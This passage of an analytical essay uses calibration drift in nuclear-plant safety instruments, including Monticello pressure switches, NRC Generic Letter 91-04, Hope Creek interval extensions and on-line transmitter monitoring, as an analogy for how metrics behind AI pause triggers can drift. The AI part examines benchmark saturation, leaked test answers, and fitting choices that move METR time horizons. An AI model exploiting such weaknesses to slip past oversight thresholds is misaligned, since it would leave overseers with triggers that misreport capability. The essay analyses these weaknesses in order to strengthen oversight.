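uncertainty at time *t* = *s* × √(1 + *t*²/Σ*tᵢ*²)

For Monticello's 210 intervals, the square root at 30 months is 1.008, so extrapolation appears to add less than 1 percent. But the formula covers only the uncertainty about the slope. It assumes that the line stays straight and the scatter stays constant beyond the recorded intervals, which nobody has observed. More flexible curves do not help. Castrup warns that polynomials above the third degree tend to give unstable predictions beyond the longest recorded interval.

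Monticello could have joined consecutive calibration intervals to measure drift over longer periods, because its technicians often left a switch as they found it. For example, PS-2-3-51A closed at 581 psig when a technician left it in February 2000. The next technician found it at 583 psig in November 2001 and did not adjust it, and in May 2003 it closed at 585 psig, a drift of +4 psi over 38.9 months. The plant's tables contain 23 such runs longer than any single interval, ranging from 28 to 77 months and averaging 40 months. The standard deviation of their drifts is 8.9 psi, only slightly more than the 8.2 psi of the whole record, and the largest drift is a fall of 19 psi.

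This evidence that drift levels off is weaker than it looks because of how the runs are selected. A run includes only switches that were close enough to their mark at each intermediate check for the technician to leave them unadjusted, so the switches that had drifted furthest by then are excluded. If this selection keeps drift small in the first part of a run, the total will be about one interval's worth even when drift accumulates in independent steps. The same bias affects any plant that joins intervals as the staff recommended, unless its technicians leave instruments unadjusted regardless of what they find.

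## The case for a longer calibration interval and the checks that follow it

A projected drift figure is not enough on its own to let a plant calibrate less often. Where the licence fixes the interval, the owner has to ask the NRC to change it. The requests for Monticello, Perry, Grand Gulf and Hope Creek were all based on Generic Letter 91-04. Following the letter is optional, but the NRC warned that requests that departed from it would take longer to review.

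### The seven actions as an argument

The letter lists seven things for a plant to confirm or describe. Together they form an argument that, after up to 30 months without calibration, the instruments will still behave as the safety analysis assumes.

| Premise | Evidence the plant supplies |
|---|---|
| 1. Drift has exceeded acceptable limits only on rare occasions. | As-found and as-left records, and a history in which other tests found most faults |
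| 2. The plant knows how far each type of instrument drifts in each application. | A statistical analysis of those records, with its method and assumptions |
| 3. The plant knows how far each type may drift in 30 months. | A projection for each type, and a list of the channels affected |
| 4. The setpoints leave room for that much drift. | A comparison with the drift allowance and, if necessary, new setpoints or a new safety analysis |
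| 5. Operators can still shut the plant down safely with instruments that have drifted that far. | A check of the instruments and controls used for shutdown |
| 6. The limits in the technicians' procedures agree with the calculations. | A review of the test procedures |
| 7. The plant will notice if the projection is wrong. | A programme for monitoring later calibrations |

The letter calls for drift figures with "a high probability and a high degree of confidence" but gives no number for either. Plants usually meet this with a 95/95 tolerance interval.

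The projection to 30 months is the weakest premise, because a plant cannot test it in advance. The monitoring programme partly compensates by limiting how long the plant relies on a wrong projection.

The NRC included the check on procedures because owners had run into problems when asked to show that their test limits matched their setpoint calculations. If the technician's data sheet still has the old limits, an instrument can pass its calibration while violating the assumptions of the new calculation.

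### How often is rare?

Under the letter, a plant should keep its present calibration interval if its instruments have drifted too far on "other than rare occasions", because drift would become a greater safety problem if the interval were extended. The NRC did not define "rare".

FENOC told the NRC that since 1990 technicians at Perry had recorded 19 as-found values beyond the allowable value for reasons other than the Rosemount oil leaks, and it attributed all 19 to drift. It had reviewed about 1,160 valid calibrations over eight years, so the rate was 1.6 percent.

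FENOC argued that a few such cases should be expected, since a 95/95 interval leaves a small share of readings outside. The arithmetic supports this. Only one edge of the band matters for an allowable value, and a band that covers exactly 95 percent of drifts leaves 2.5 percent beyond each edge, which would be 29 of 1,160 calibrations. Perry's allowable values also include the sensor's drift over a whole refuelling cycle, so the comparison is roughly fair.

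However, the count excludes the oil leaks, which explained many of Perry's exceedances. Leaving out the leaking transmitters gives a better forecast if they are gone, but a worse description of the past, because those channels were beyond their limits too. FENOC did not give their number in its answer, but another 19 would double the rate to 3.3 percent.

A single rate for the whole plant can also hide a type of instrument that performs poorly. Nineteen exceedances spread over every model would be unremarkable, but if they all came from one model with 100 calibrations, its rate would be 19 percent and its interval should not be lengthened. Since the letter requires drift figures for each make, model, range and application, it makes sense to count exceedances the same way.

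The rate would probably rise with a longer interval too. Suppose all the calibrations were 18 months apart and drift was normally distributed around zero. An exceedance rate of 1.6 percent puts the limit about 2.13 standard deviations from the mean. If the scatter grew with the square root of time, the limit would be 1.85 standard deviations away at 24 months, and the rate would double to 3.2 percent. If the scatter grew linearly, the rate would reach 5.5 percent. Some of Perry's calibrations were only months apart, so the real increase could be larger.

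A rate of 1.6 percent is reasonably low, but it gives little information about the proposed interval, which has to be assessed by comparing projected drift with the drift allowance.

### Monticello's margin of 0.8 psi

Monticello Nuclear Generating Plant projected a drift of 22.2 psi. This was within the existing allowances of 24.5 psi for the reactor-pressure switches and 23.0 psi for the turbine switches, so the engineers did not change the setpoint calculations.

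They also applied a stricter tolerance factor to the unprojected figure, which raised it from 17.6 to 18.3 psi. They kept the projected figure, 22.2 psi, because it was larger. This check changes the result only when the projection adds almost nothing.

The margin between the projected drift and the allowance for the turbine switches was 0.8 psi. Both figures are 2.0 percent of span when rounded as the plant rounded them. The engineers' choices about how to group the data, treat the failed switch and model the growth of drift each changed the projection by more than that margin. Restoring the failed switch's reading, for example, gives a projection of about 26 psi. The comparison has a yes-or-no answer, but the projected drift is uncertain by several psi in either direction.

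Raising the drift allowance from 23.0 to 26 psi would have had little effect on the plant's 2009 setpoint calculation. It lowers the highest setpoint from 105.0 to 102.7 psig before the two final deductions, and the plant chose 95 psig. When the margin is this small, adopting the larger allowance is easier to defend than arguing over which analysis is right.

### When projected drift exceeds the allowance

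The letter gives a plant two options if the projection is too large. The plant can move the trip setpoint further from the analytical limit. This brings the trip closer to normal operating conditions, and it requires a licence amendment if the setpoint is in the licence. Or the plant can keep the setpoint and redo the safety analysis to show that the plant would stay within its safety limits even if the instrument acted later than the old analysis assumed.

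Owners can also replace the instruments. NRC's *H. B. Robinson Steam Electric Plant, Unit No. 2* (2018) approved 24-month intervals for a plant in South Carolina on condition that its owner replace certain pressure switches. The licence condition refers to the owner's application for details and does not give drift as the reason. If none of these remedies is practical, the plant can keep an instrument on its old interval and calibrate it during a mid-cycle shutdown or, where safe, at power.

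### The standing of EPRI's guideline

Most of the drift studies discussed so far follow EPRI's guideline TR-103335, first published in March 1994. In December 1997 the NRC staff sent EPRI a status report that found the guidance generally acceptable for extending calibration intervals from 18 to 24 months, apart from the objections described in earlier sections.

EPRI issued Revision 1 in October 1998, with methods for testing outliers, normality and time dependence. According to the NRC's evaluation of Hope Creek, EPRI did not submit it for review, but some owners cited it in their applications. Monticello's 2003 analysis follows Revision 1. When Perry applied, the NRC staff pointed out that they had not approved Revision 1 and asked whether the plant's spreadsheets covered the analyses the staff had recommended. FENOC replied that neither edition dealt adequately with the relation between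 drift and time, so it had added its own tests.

In July 2013, fifteen years after Revision 1 of the guideline appeared, the NRC told EPRI that using it introduced a computational error of low safety significance. The NRC said owners who cited Revision 1 would have to supply additional information, and its staff asked EPRI to correct the guideline and submit a second revision. The Hope Creek evaluation describes the letter but does not identify the faulty computation, so readers cannot tell from it whether the error affected Monticello's 22.2 psi. Entergy's monitoring standard for Grand Gulf, signed in November 2013, still lists Revision 1 as a reference.

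Revision 2 followed in January 2014. The staff have since accepted applications that use it from Fermi 2, Prairie Island and Hope Creek, but the NRC's account of the guideline's history records no general endorsement. For Hope Creek, the staff assessed the parts of the method that the plant had used. They compared its definitions and its formulas for combining errors with the 2018 ISA standard, and its statistical tables with the NRC's statistics handbook. These checks show that the formulas are standard, but not whether the plant grouped its instruments sensibly or chose the right rule for projecting drift, which mattered more at Monticello.

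### Hope Creek's approval

PSEG applied for the change in May 2024, and the NRC approved it in July 2025. For calibrations then done every 18 months, PSEG retrieved records from at least five operating cycles and projected drift to 30 months, usually as a 95/95 interval. Its method for groups with fewer than 30 calibrations combined the manufacturer's drift and accuracy figures with an allowance for calibration error. New drift values went into some setpoint calculations, but no setpoint or allowable value in the licence had to change.

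The review of past failures shows how the plant and the staff applied "rare" in practice. Where a calibration had found a failure, PSEG typically described it as unique and "not indicative of a repetitive time-based failure mechanism", and the staff agreed. In one case, the power displayed by a neutron monitor used at low power had risen from about 1 percent to about 6 percent over three or four days while the reactor's power stayed the same, and technicians found an overheated circuit module. This case supports PSEG's view, since a longer calibration interval would have made little difference to a fault that developed within days and was visible on the display.

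The case of a radiation monitor on one of the plant's vents is less clear. Technicians test it with small radioactive sources of known strength. Two of the readings were 13 and 16 percent below the bottom of the acceptable range, and the technicians replaced the faulty parts. For a radiation monitor, reading low is the unsafe direction. A gradual loss of sensitivity would also produce two readings that are low by similar proportions, and such a loss would grow over a longer interval. The evaluation does not rule this out. Any failure is unique the first time it happens, so the label "unique" is persuasive only if someone has compared the monitor with others of its type.

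In some cases the plant had too little history, and the staff accepted monitoring instead. One example is the requirement for position indicators on the valves that seal the containment building. PSEG had at least five cycles of records with no failures for the valves inside containment, but it had moved the outside valves to an 18-month interval only in 2019 and 2020. It argued that the outside valves should perform like the inside ones and promised to track them over the next two refuelling cycles.

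The safety relief valves, which open to release excess pressure, also had a short record, in their case because the plant had replaced the old model between 2018 and 2021. The old valves tended to stick and open too late. The plant had tested 17 of the new pilot assemblies, a very small sample, and one of them (6 percent) had drifted outside the 3 percent tolerance, in the safe direction. The staff accepted the longer interval, and PSEG relied partly on continued trending of the results.

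### Calibrations every 48 months

The approval also lengthened some intervals from 36 to 48 months, or 60 with the grace period. Most of the changes in this group concern functional tests of pumps, diesel generators and logic, but four are channel calibrations. They cover:

- the relays that detect a loss of voltage on the emergency electrical buses
- reactor vessel pressure, under two separate requirements
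- the high water level trip for the feedwater system and main turbine

This goes well beyond the staff's earlier position. In the 1997 review that FENOC excerpts, they limited their guidance to extensions from 18 to 24 months. They saw "significant unresolved issues" in using records from 18 months or less to justify anything longer, and in possible failures in instruments left unattended for more than 24 months. In 1999 they told Perry that they had not accepted longer extensions except as emergency relief. Perry had asked to move two tests from 60 to 72 months and withdrew both requests. The tests were of a battery and a circuit breaker's spark suppression, so the exchange did not settle the question for instruments.

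Hope Creek had a better starting point than a plant with only 18-month records because it had already moved these calibrations to 36 months under another programme. Extending the interval from 36 to 60 months is the same proportional increase as going from 18 to 30, and the instruments had already run longer between calibrations than the period that worried the staff in 1997.

However, PSEG retrieved records from only two operating cycles for these instruments, compared with at least five for the others. If these were the plant's 18-month fuel cycles, they cover about one 36-month interval for each instrument. Even if PSEG meant two full 36-month intervals, a function with four channels would supply only eight calibrations. With no failures in eight calibrations, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 31 percent per calibration.

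In its evaluation of each of the four requirements, the NRC reports that the plant had found no previous failures and concludes that any effect on safety would be small. It gives no drift figures there and does not return to the concerns of 1997. For the tests that are not calibrations, PSEG had argued that the letter's reference to 18 months was "pretextual rather than prescriptive" and that the same reasoning applied at 36. The same form of argument can be used for the longer interval, but a plant has to gather new evidence each time it extends the interval, and at 36 months it gathers that evidence half as fast as at 18.

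### Monitoring after the change

At Grand Gulf, Entergy turned the letter's last action into a written routine. Technicians record as-found and as-left values at every calibration, and engineers enter them in a database within six months of a refuelling outage. Design engineers then review each group of instruments and finish within nine months of the outage. The main rules are:

| Finding | Response |
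|---|---|
| One as-found value outside its tolerance for the first time | Inspect the instrument, record the event and return it to service |
| As-found values outside tolerance in two or more of the last five calibrations | Treat the instrument as malfunctioning and consider replacing it |
| An as-found value beyond the allowable value on the unsafe side | Take the action the licence requires and file a condition report, the plant's internal fault report |
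| An instrument that technicians cannot reset within the as-left tolerance | Repair or replace it |
| Several instruments of one type outside tolerance because of drift | Repeat the drift analysis with the new data and revise the setpoint calculations |
| A group whose mean has shifted, or whose longest intervals drift to one side | Evaluate the cause and revise the drift calculation |

Under the standard, engineers also return to the drift calculation if the readings no longer fit a normal distribution, unless the readings cluster more tightly around the centre than a normal distribution would, in which case assuming normality is conservative. If an entire instrument model keeps exceeding its tolerance and only the calibration frequency has changed, the engineers consider a shorter interval or a larger drift allowance.

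The rule of two in five is a sensible compromise. If a sound instrument has a 5 percent chance of falling outside its tolerance at each calibration, it will do so at least twice in five calibrations about 2 percent of the time, so the rule would flag about one in a group of 50 by chance. But at 24-month intervals, five calibrations cover about a decade, and even two bad readings in a row take two years to collect.

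The same delay affects the check on the projection. The first calibration after a full-length interval comes 24 to 30 months after the change, and the engineers may take another nine months to review the group, so a small error in the projection could go unnoticed for more than three years. A large error should show up sooner, because any drift beyond the calculated limit requires a condition report as soon as engineers enter it.

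Repeating the analysis can also weaken the check. If instruments begin to drift further and engineers add the new readings to the record, the calculated drift grows and the as-found tolerance grows with it, so behaviour that once triggered an investigation passes. This is acceptable if the setpoint moves as well and someone has explained the change. In 1997 the NRC staff advised that a plant repeating its analysis should try to discover why the first one was wrong. They wanted a new analysis whenever drift exceeded limits the plant had set in advance. FENOC made a slightly weaker commitment for Perry, to do a new analysis when an investigation identified drift as a probable cause.

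Grand Gulf's analysis misses some drift. When technicians cannot reset an instrument, the engineers consider it failed and leave its last as-found value out of the database. The programme also omits certain limit switches and level switches because the plant does not expect their drift to grow with time, so it will not correct that judgment if it is wrong. Entergy's standard is inconsistent about the software. It classes the software as safety-related in one passage, but warns in another that it is not quality-assured and that nobody should decide whether an instrument is operable from its output alone.

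### Setting intervals by risk

Hope Creek moved its calibrations to 36 months by a different route. In 2011 the NRC let the plant move most of its test intervals out of the licence and into a Surveillance Frequency Control Program, which the plant runs itself. The owner can then change an interval under the programme's rules without requesting a licence amendment each time. EPRI's *Extend Calibration Intervals Using Historical Calibration Data* (2020), a guide for plants planning interval extensions, lists an industry method for setting test frequencies according to risk.

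A plant may have so many redundant channels that testing one of them less often hardly changes the estimated chance of an accident. The setpoint margin may still be too small to cover the drift, so a calibration needs a drift figure whichever route the owner takes.

PSEG could have used its programme for the move to a 24-month fuel cycle, but it asked the NRC to apply the generic letter instead. The NRC added a licence condition that gives these extensions a one-time exemption from the programme but applies the programme to any later ones. The four calibrations were therefore extended to 36 months under the programme and then to 48 under the generic letter. Hope Creek's programme requires extra monitoring of high-risk equipment whose test intervals have been lengthened under it. This partly addresses the concern that successive extensions could add up without anyone reviewing the total.

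### Watching transmitters while the plant runs

On-line monitoring replaces the fixed interval with a check on each transmitter's condition. The plant computer already records the signals of redundant transmitters, which measure the same pressure, level or flow. Software averages these signals and calculates how far each one is from the average. If the difference exceeds a limit, the transmitter gets a calibration check at the next outage, while the others may be able to skip theirs.

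British Energy introduced on-line monitoring to extend calibration intervals at Sizewell B in England, in a project that began in 2001, after obtaining approval from the British nuclear inspectorate. *Plant Application of On-Line Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension of Safety-Related Instruments* (Hashemian, 2006) describes the results. Calibrating the protection system's transmitters inside containment took about 25 days, and the company wanted 20-day outages. At the first outage, it extended the interval for 70 percent of the candidate transmitters. Another 10 percent qualified, but the company calibrated them anyway as a precaution. When compared with manual calibrations, some results for flow, pressure and level transmitters were non-conservative, and the study examines these case by case.

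The expected saving was $5 million per operating cycle, mainly from shorter outages. By contrast, EPRI estimates that extending intervals from historical records costs $1 million to $5 million per reactor and saves less than $1 million a year, including about 2,000 hours of labour. It gives a payback period of one to five years, but a $5 million project that saves less than $1 million a year would take longer. These figures leave out the value of running for 24 months between refuellings, which is the main reason for most of the American requests. The Sizewell figures come from Hashemian's firm, Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS), which carried out the monitoring and so has an interest in the method.

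In 2020, AMS asked the NRC to review its method for American plants. NRC's *Draft Safety Evaluation* of the AMS report considers 35 ways three types of transmitter can fail, of which drift monitoring can identify 31. The other four are a change in the viscosity of the fill fluid, counted once for each type, and blocked holes in a ceramic part that only one type has. Ordinary calibration does not reveal these faults either. They can slow a transmitter's response, which AMS proposed to detect by analysing small, rapid fluctuations in the signal.

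The method covers only transmitters that measure pressure or infer level or flow from it. It would not work for Monticello's switches, which give no continuous signal to compare. A plant at steady power also holds most quantities nearly constant, so its data show how a transmitter reads near the operating point, which may be some way from the trip point. Start-up and shutdown data can cover more of the range, and Hashemian treats their availability as one of the method's technical issues.

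### When most of a group drifts together

The NRC staff's main concern about comparing transmitters with their average was that all of them might drift at once. A monitoring programme has to be able to detect cases like the one at Wolsong, where nine of twelve steam generator level transmitters in one shutdown system were outside their allowable values.

If a rule had engineers review each instrument separately, all nine could have counted as first occurrences, and technicians could have reset them and returned them to service. Entergy's standard instead requires engineers to search the last five calibrations of every similar instrument before closing the report. If several instruments in one application have failed, the engineers look for causes other than drift, such as a change in scaling or test equipment. That search would have shown the pattern at Wolsong, but only once the engineers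 had the records, which took eight months to arrive in full.

On-line monitoring would not need those records, but it could flag the wrong transmitter. Suppose three transmitters measure the same level and two of them have drifted upwards by 3 percent of span. The average is then 2 percent too high. The two faulty transmitters differ from it by 1 percent and the accurate one by 2 percent, so a limit of 1.5 percent flags only the accurate one. If all three drift upwards by 3 percent, their readings match and the software flags nothing.

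The AMS method therefore limits how long a redundant group may run before at least one member is calibrated. In the example where all three transmitters have drifted, the calibrated transmitter's as-found reading would show the 3 percent error directly. After the reset, that transmitter would also disagree with the other two. The NRC staff asked AMS for evidence from operating plants on how likely shared drift was to go undetected, and AMS supplied several comparisons.

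Calibrating one transmitter at a time also makes a faulty gauge easier to detect. If technicians calibrate a whole group on the same day, as they usually did at Monticello, a faulty gauge shifts every transmitter and leaves no unaffected signal for comparison. If the gauge shifts only one transmitter, that transmitter's signal will differ from the others as soon as it returns to service, so the plant does not have to wait two years for the next as-found reading.

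## How an AI trigger metric can drift

A pause trigger is a rule that restricts AI development once a measured quantity passes a stated value. The quantity corresponds to the steam pressure in a reactor, and the test that measures it corresponds to the pressure switch. Besides the test questions, the result depends on the software that lets a model use tools, the time the model is allowed, the grading and the statistical fit. Any of these other factors can change while the written threshold stays the same.

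Existing and proposed thresholds use four kinds of metric. The simplest is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Crossing either threshold triggers extra safety duties rather than a pause, but a pause rule could use the same metric.

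Companies also watch benchmark scores, the share of a fixed set of problems that a model solves. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes tracking software engineering ability as an important part of the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length, in hours of human expert work, at which a model has an even chance of success.

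The last metric is how much AI contributes to AI research. Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, include such a threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets it when capabilities are advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

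### What can change between two readings

Suppose model A led last year under version 1 of a test, and model B leads this year under version 2. If S(B, 2) is the score of model B under version 2, the change in the leading score splits into two parts:

S(B, 2) − S(A, 1) = [S(B, 1) − S(A, 1)] + [S(B, 2) − S(B, 1)]

The first bracket compares two models on the same test. It normally reflects real capability growth, which the trigger is meant to detect. This growth is not drift, just as a real rise in steam pressure is not instrument drift. The second bracket is measurement drift, because it compares one model with itself under two versions of the test. If an evaluator drops version 1 before testing model B on it, S(B, 1) is never measured and nobody can separate the two brackets.

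The equation has no separate term for two other problems. Meaning drift is a change in what a given score implies about the capability or danger the trigger was written for. Saturation occurs when leading models score so near the maximum that the first bracket stays small even if B is much better than A.

METR's time horizons for two Anthropic models show how easily a change in measurement can be mixed up with a change in the models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The news site Aigazine reported about 14.5 hours, three times as long, for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. But METR had moved to a larger set of tasks in between, and the second figure contained a fitting mistake that METR corrected within two weeks.

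### Real growth at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. As Cotra summarizes it, capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. AI's own contribution to the research is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold, while Anthropic wrote in its share offering filing that the company "may imminently meet" it.

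This is real growth, but its measured pace depends on the instrument. METR took the pace from Anthropic's internal version of an index that, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. A ratio of two rates cancels any error that stretches the whole scale equally, but not a change in the scale partway along. If gaining a point on the index took half as much real improvement in 2026 as in 2024, the index would show the pace doubling even if real improvement had not sped up. METR also used other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot repeat the check.

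The number also depends on which part of research the metric describes. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress requires research to improve training efficiency 2 to 3 times as fast. Because researchers also need compute for experiments, that requires research labour to speed up by a factor of roughly 4 to 9. Thresholds of "twice the progress" and "four times the labour" could therefore be reached at about the same time. A company that switched from one metric to the other but kept the same number would move its trigger a long way.

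### One model, several time horizons

METR gives each model about 230 tasks, from one-second jobs to some that take a human more than 20 hours, and fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Until 3 March 2026 the fitting procedure included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so its curve reaches 50 percent only near the longest tasks, and a shallower curve reaches it at an even longer task length. The mistake therefore raised the horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones, which exaggerated growth. An error that multiplied every horizon by the same factor would not have changed the growth rate. METR (2026) analysed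 the modelling in March and put the correction at up to 20 percent for recent models.

The same analysis contains several other estimates for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|
| As first published in February 2026 | 14.5 hours |
| After the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in the human task times | 7 h 38 min |
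| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

METR actually made only the revision between the first and second rows. The other rows show how far the published figure could move if METR changed its choices again. METR considers some of the alternatives, such as using only private tasks, just as reasonable.

The third row is the most awkward for a trigger, because the model's horizon falls by three hours when failures on short tasks become successes. Those occasional failures had flattened the curve. Without them, it drops more steeply and crosses 50 percent at a shorter task length. A developer could therefore fix a real weakness in a model and move its horizon away from the threshold.

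The private-task figure differs from the headline figure mainly because of a handful of public machine-learning problems. Opus 4.6 solved one of them on every attempt, while Opus 4.5 never had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorization. The gain is probably real, but it covers a narrow kind of work and adds nearly five hours to the headline figure. *How to game the METR plot* points out that, under the logistic assumption, a new model that solves one more task is almost certain to continue the trend.

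These shifts are easier to judge in months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot. At that pace, the March correction amounts to about one month of progress, and leaving out the public tasks to about three. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the human task times and found that a systematic error in them could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the same pace, such an error could make a trigger set at a fixed number of hours trip nearly five months early or late.

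The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of that reanalysis. An error that scales every measurement by the same factor cancels out of a growth rate, just as a constant gauge error cancels out of an as-found minus as-left difference. A trigger based on the growth rate would be steadier than one based on the level, but it could trip while models were still weak and fail to trip while capable models improved slowly.

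These shifts all fall within a wide range of random uncertainty. The original 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 6 to nearly 98 hours, so the March correction was small by comparison. The correction still matters because a change of method shifts the estimates for all the strong models in the same direction, so testing more models does not average it out.

### Saturation

A logistic curve also shows why a test loses its value near the top of its range. Let θ be a model's ability, b the difficulty of a set of equally hard questions, and a the steepness of the curve:

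P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The slope, or the rate at which the score changes with ability, is a·P(1 − P). It is 0.25a at a score of 50 percent and 0.0475a at 95 percent. A one-point scoring error therefore corresponds to a change in ability about 5.3 times as large (0.25/0.0475) at 95 percent as at 50 percent, and about 25 times as large at 99 percent.

This applies to errors of a fixed size, such as a wrong answer key. Random error behaves better. With n independent questions the standard error of the score is √(P(1 − P)/n), which shrinks near the ceiling, and dividing by the slope gives the standard error in ability:

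1 / (a√(n·P(1 − P)))

At 95 percent this is only about 2.3 times as large as at 50 percent. Adding questions reduces it, but not the error caused by an answer key that is wrong at the same rate throughout.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) introduced a set of expert questions from many fields, on which the best model scored 8 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Part of the rise may come from the tools. At 74.2 percent, a one-point error in the score produces an error in estimated ability only 1.3 times as large as it would at 50 percent, so the exam still separates models reasonably well.

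FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is closer to its maximum score. Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), had predicted 32 percent by the end of 2026, and models reached 94 percent by September. At 94 percent, a one-point error in the score corresponds to 4.4 times as large an error in measured ability as it does at 50 percent. If the problems were equally hard, going from 94 to 99 percent would take as large a gain in ability as going from 50 to 86 percent. In practice the problems vary in difficulty, and the last few may be much harder or faulty.

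A trigger set at 50 percent on FrontierMath would have tripped well before saturation became a problem. Saturation is a problem for triggers near the top of the range and for measuring how far past a threshold the leading models have gone. Similarly, when pressure exceeds a transmitter's range, the reading shows that the pressure is high but not how high.

In a February progress report, METR (2026) called even its enlarged task suite "nearly saturated", and in May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The suite had no task longer than 30 hours, so little data constrained the right-hand end of the curve. A trigger at 40 hours would have relied on extrapolation, much as Monticello's 30-month drift figure did.

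METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now 3.6 months. Longer tasks restore the range, but adding them changes the instrument again. They are also harder to build and to time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, acknowledge that measuring such capabilities is becoming more difficult.

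### SWE-bench Verified

A test can also saturate well short of 100 percent. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software faults from 12 open-source Python projects, and a model writes a fix for each without seeing the tests that will grade it. OpenAI released this version in August 2024. Developers widely reported scores on it until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting them and advised others to stop too.

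OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent), which is 16.4 percent of the benchmark. Some tests required a function name that was not in the problem description, and others checked for features missing from it. If none of the 82 can be solved legitimately and the rest are sound, the highest legitimate score is 83.6 percent.

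The leading score rose from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, which looked like a slowdown. On the 418 problems assumed to be sound, the score rose from 89.6 to 96.8 percent, assuming that models solved none of the others. On the logistic scale, this gain in ability is about 3.6 times the gain calculated from the raw scores.

Leaked answers have the opposite effect from the flaws, making progress look too large rather than too small. Every model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks, so all of them had seen part of the benchmark in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Some of those may have been lucky guesses, but 31 problems add 6.2 points to the score, slightly more than the leading score gained in six months. The headline score doesn't show whether the leaks or the flaws have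 the larger effect.

Leakage is meaning drift. It does not change an existing model's score, but a score of 80 percent implies less skill if the model has seen some of the answers. The flawed tests are not drift, because they have been there since 2024 and a constant flaw does not move a reading.

Benchmark scores can also drift because the measurement changes. Epoch AI, a research group, reports its own runs of one benchmark on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The page records a major upgrade on 12 February 2026 to the software around the model, the test environments and the limits on how much text a model may process. When Epoch AI then retested key models, their performance improved significantly. A trigger set slightly above the old scores could have tripped that day without anyone releasing a new model. Epoch AI gave the upgraded test a new version number, and its default chart leaves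 out the earlier results.

### When a score stops meaning the same work

A high score on checkable tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review AI-written fixes that had passed the automatic grader, and found that many were not good enough to merge. Whoever sets a trigger's threshold can allow for such a gap if it stays constant, but if it widens or narrows, it becomes meaning drift.

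Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, is easiest to apply where a program can check the answer. Scores on checkable tasks may therefore improve faster than a model's other abilities, widening the gap between the two. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

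*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons with figures from inside two companies. At 80 percent success, the METR-based estimates are 33 times as long as the tasks that OpenAI's models complete in the company's own work, and 41 times as long as the equivalent tasks at Google. Naam also finds that the gap grew between June and October 2026. The METR-based estimates are weak evidence because Naam extrapolates them from capability index scores instead of using measured horizons. Curve fitting can also shift an 80 percent horizon, but only by a factor of about two in METR's tests, far too little to explain a factor of 33. If the gap really is growing, a trigger based on time horizons will tend to trip early relative to what AI can do in real-world work.

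Even on the benchmark, equal increases in time horizon can reflect unequal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. In the refit, difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A rule that restricts development after a given number of doublings would take effect after very different amounts of progress depending on the starting horizon.

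### Fixed compute thresholds

Training compute is close to the opposite case. A count of operations has little measurement drift if the counting rules stay the same, and it cannot saturate. What changes is how capable a model that many operations will buy. Researchers keep finding better architectures, data and training methods, which Anthropic has called compute multipliers. Cotra treats overall capability, or effective compute, as the product of the multipliers and the training compute. If methods become g times more efficient each year, then after t years:

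effective compute = training compute × g^t

A threshold that is meant to keep its original meaning would have to fall by the same factor.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. Over three years, that does the following to a threshold of 10²⁶ operations:

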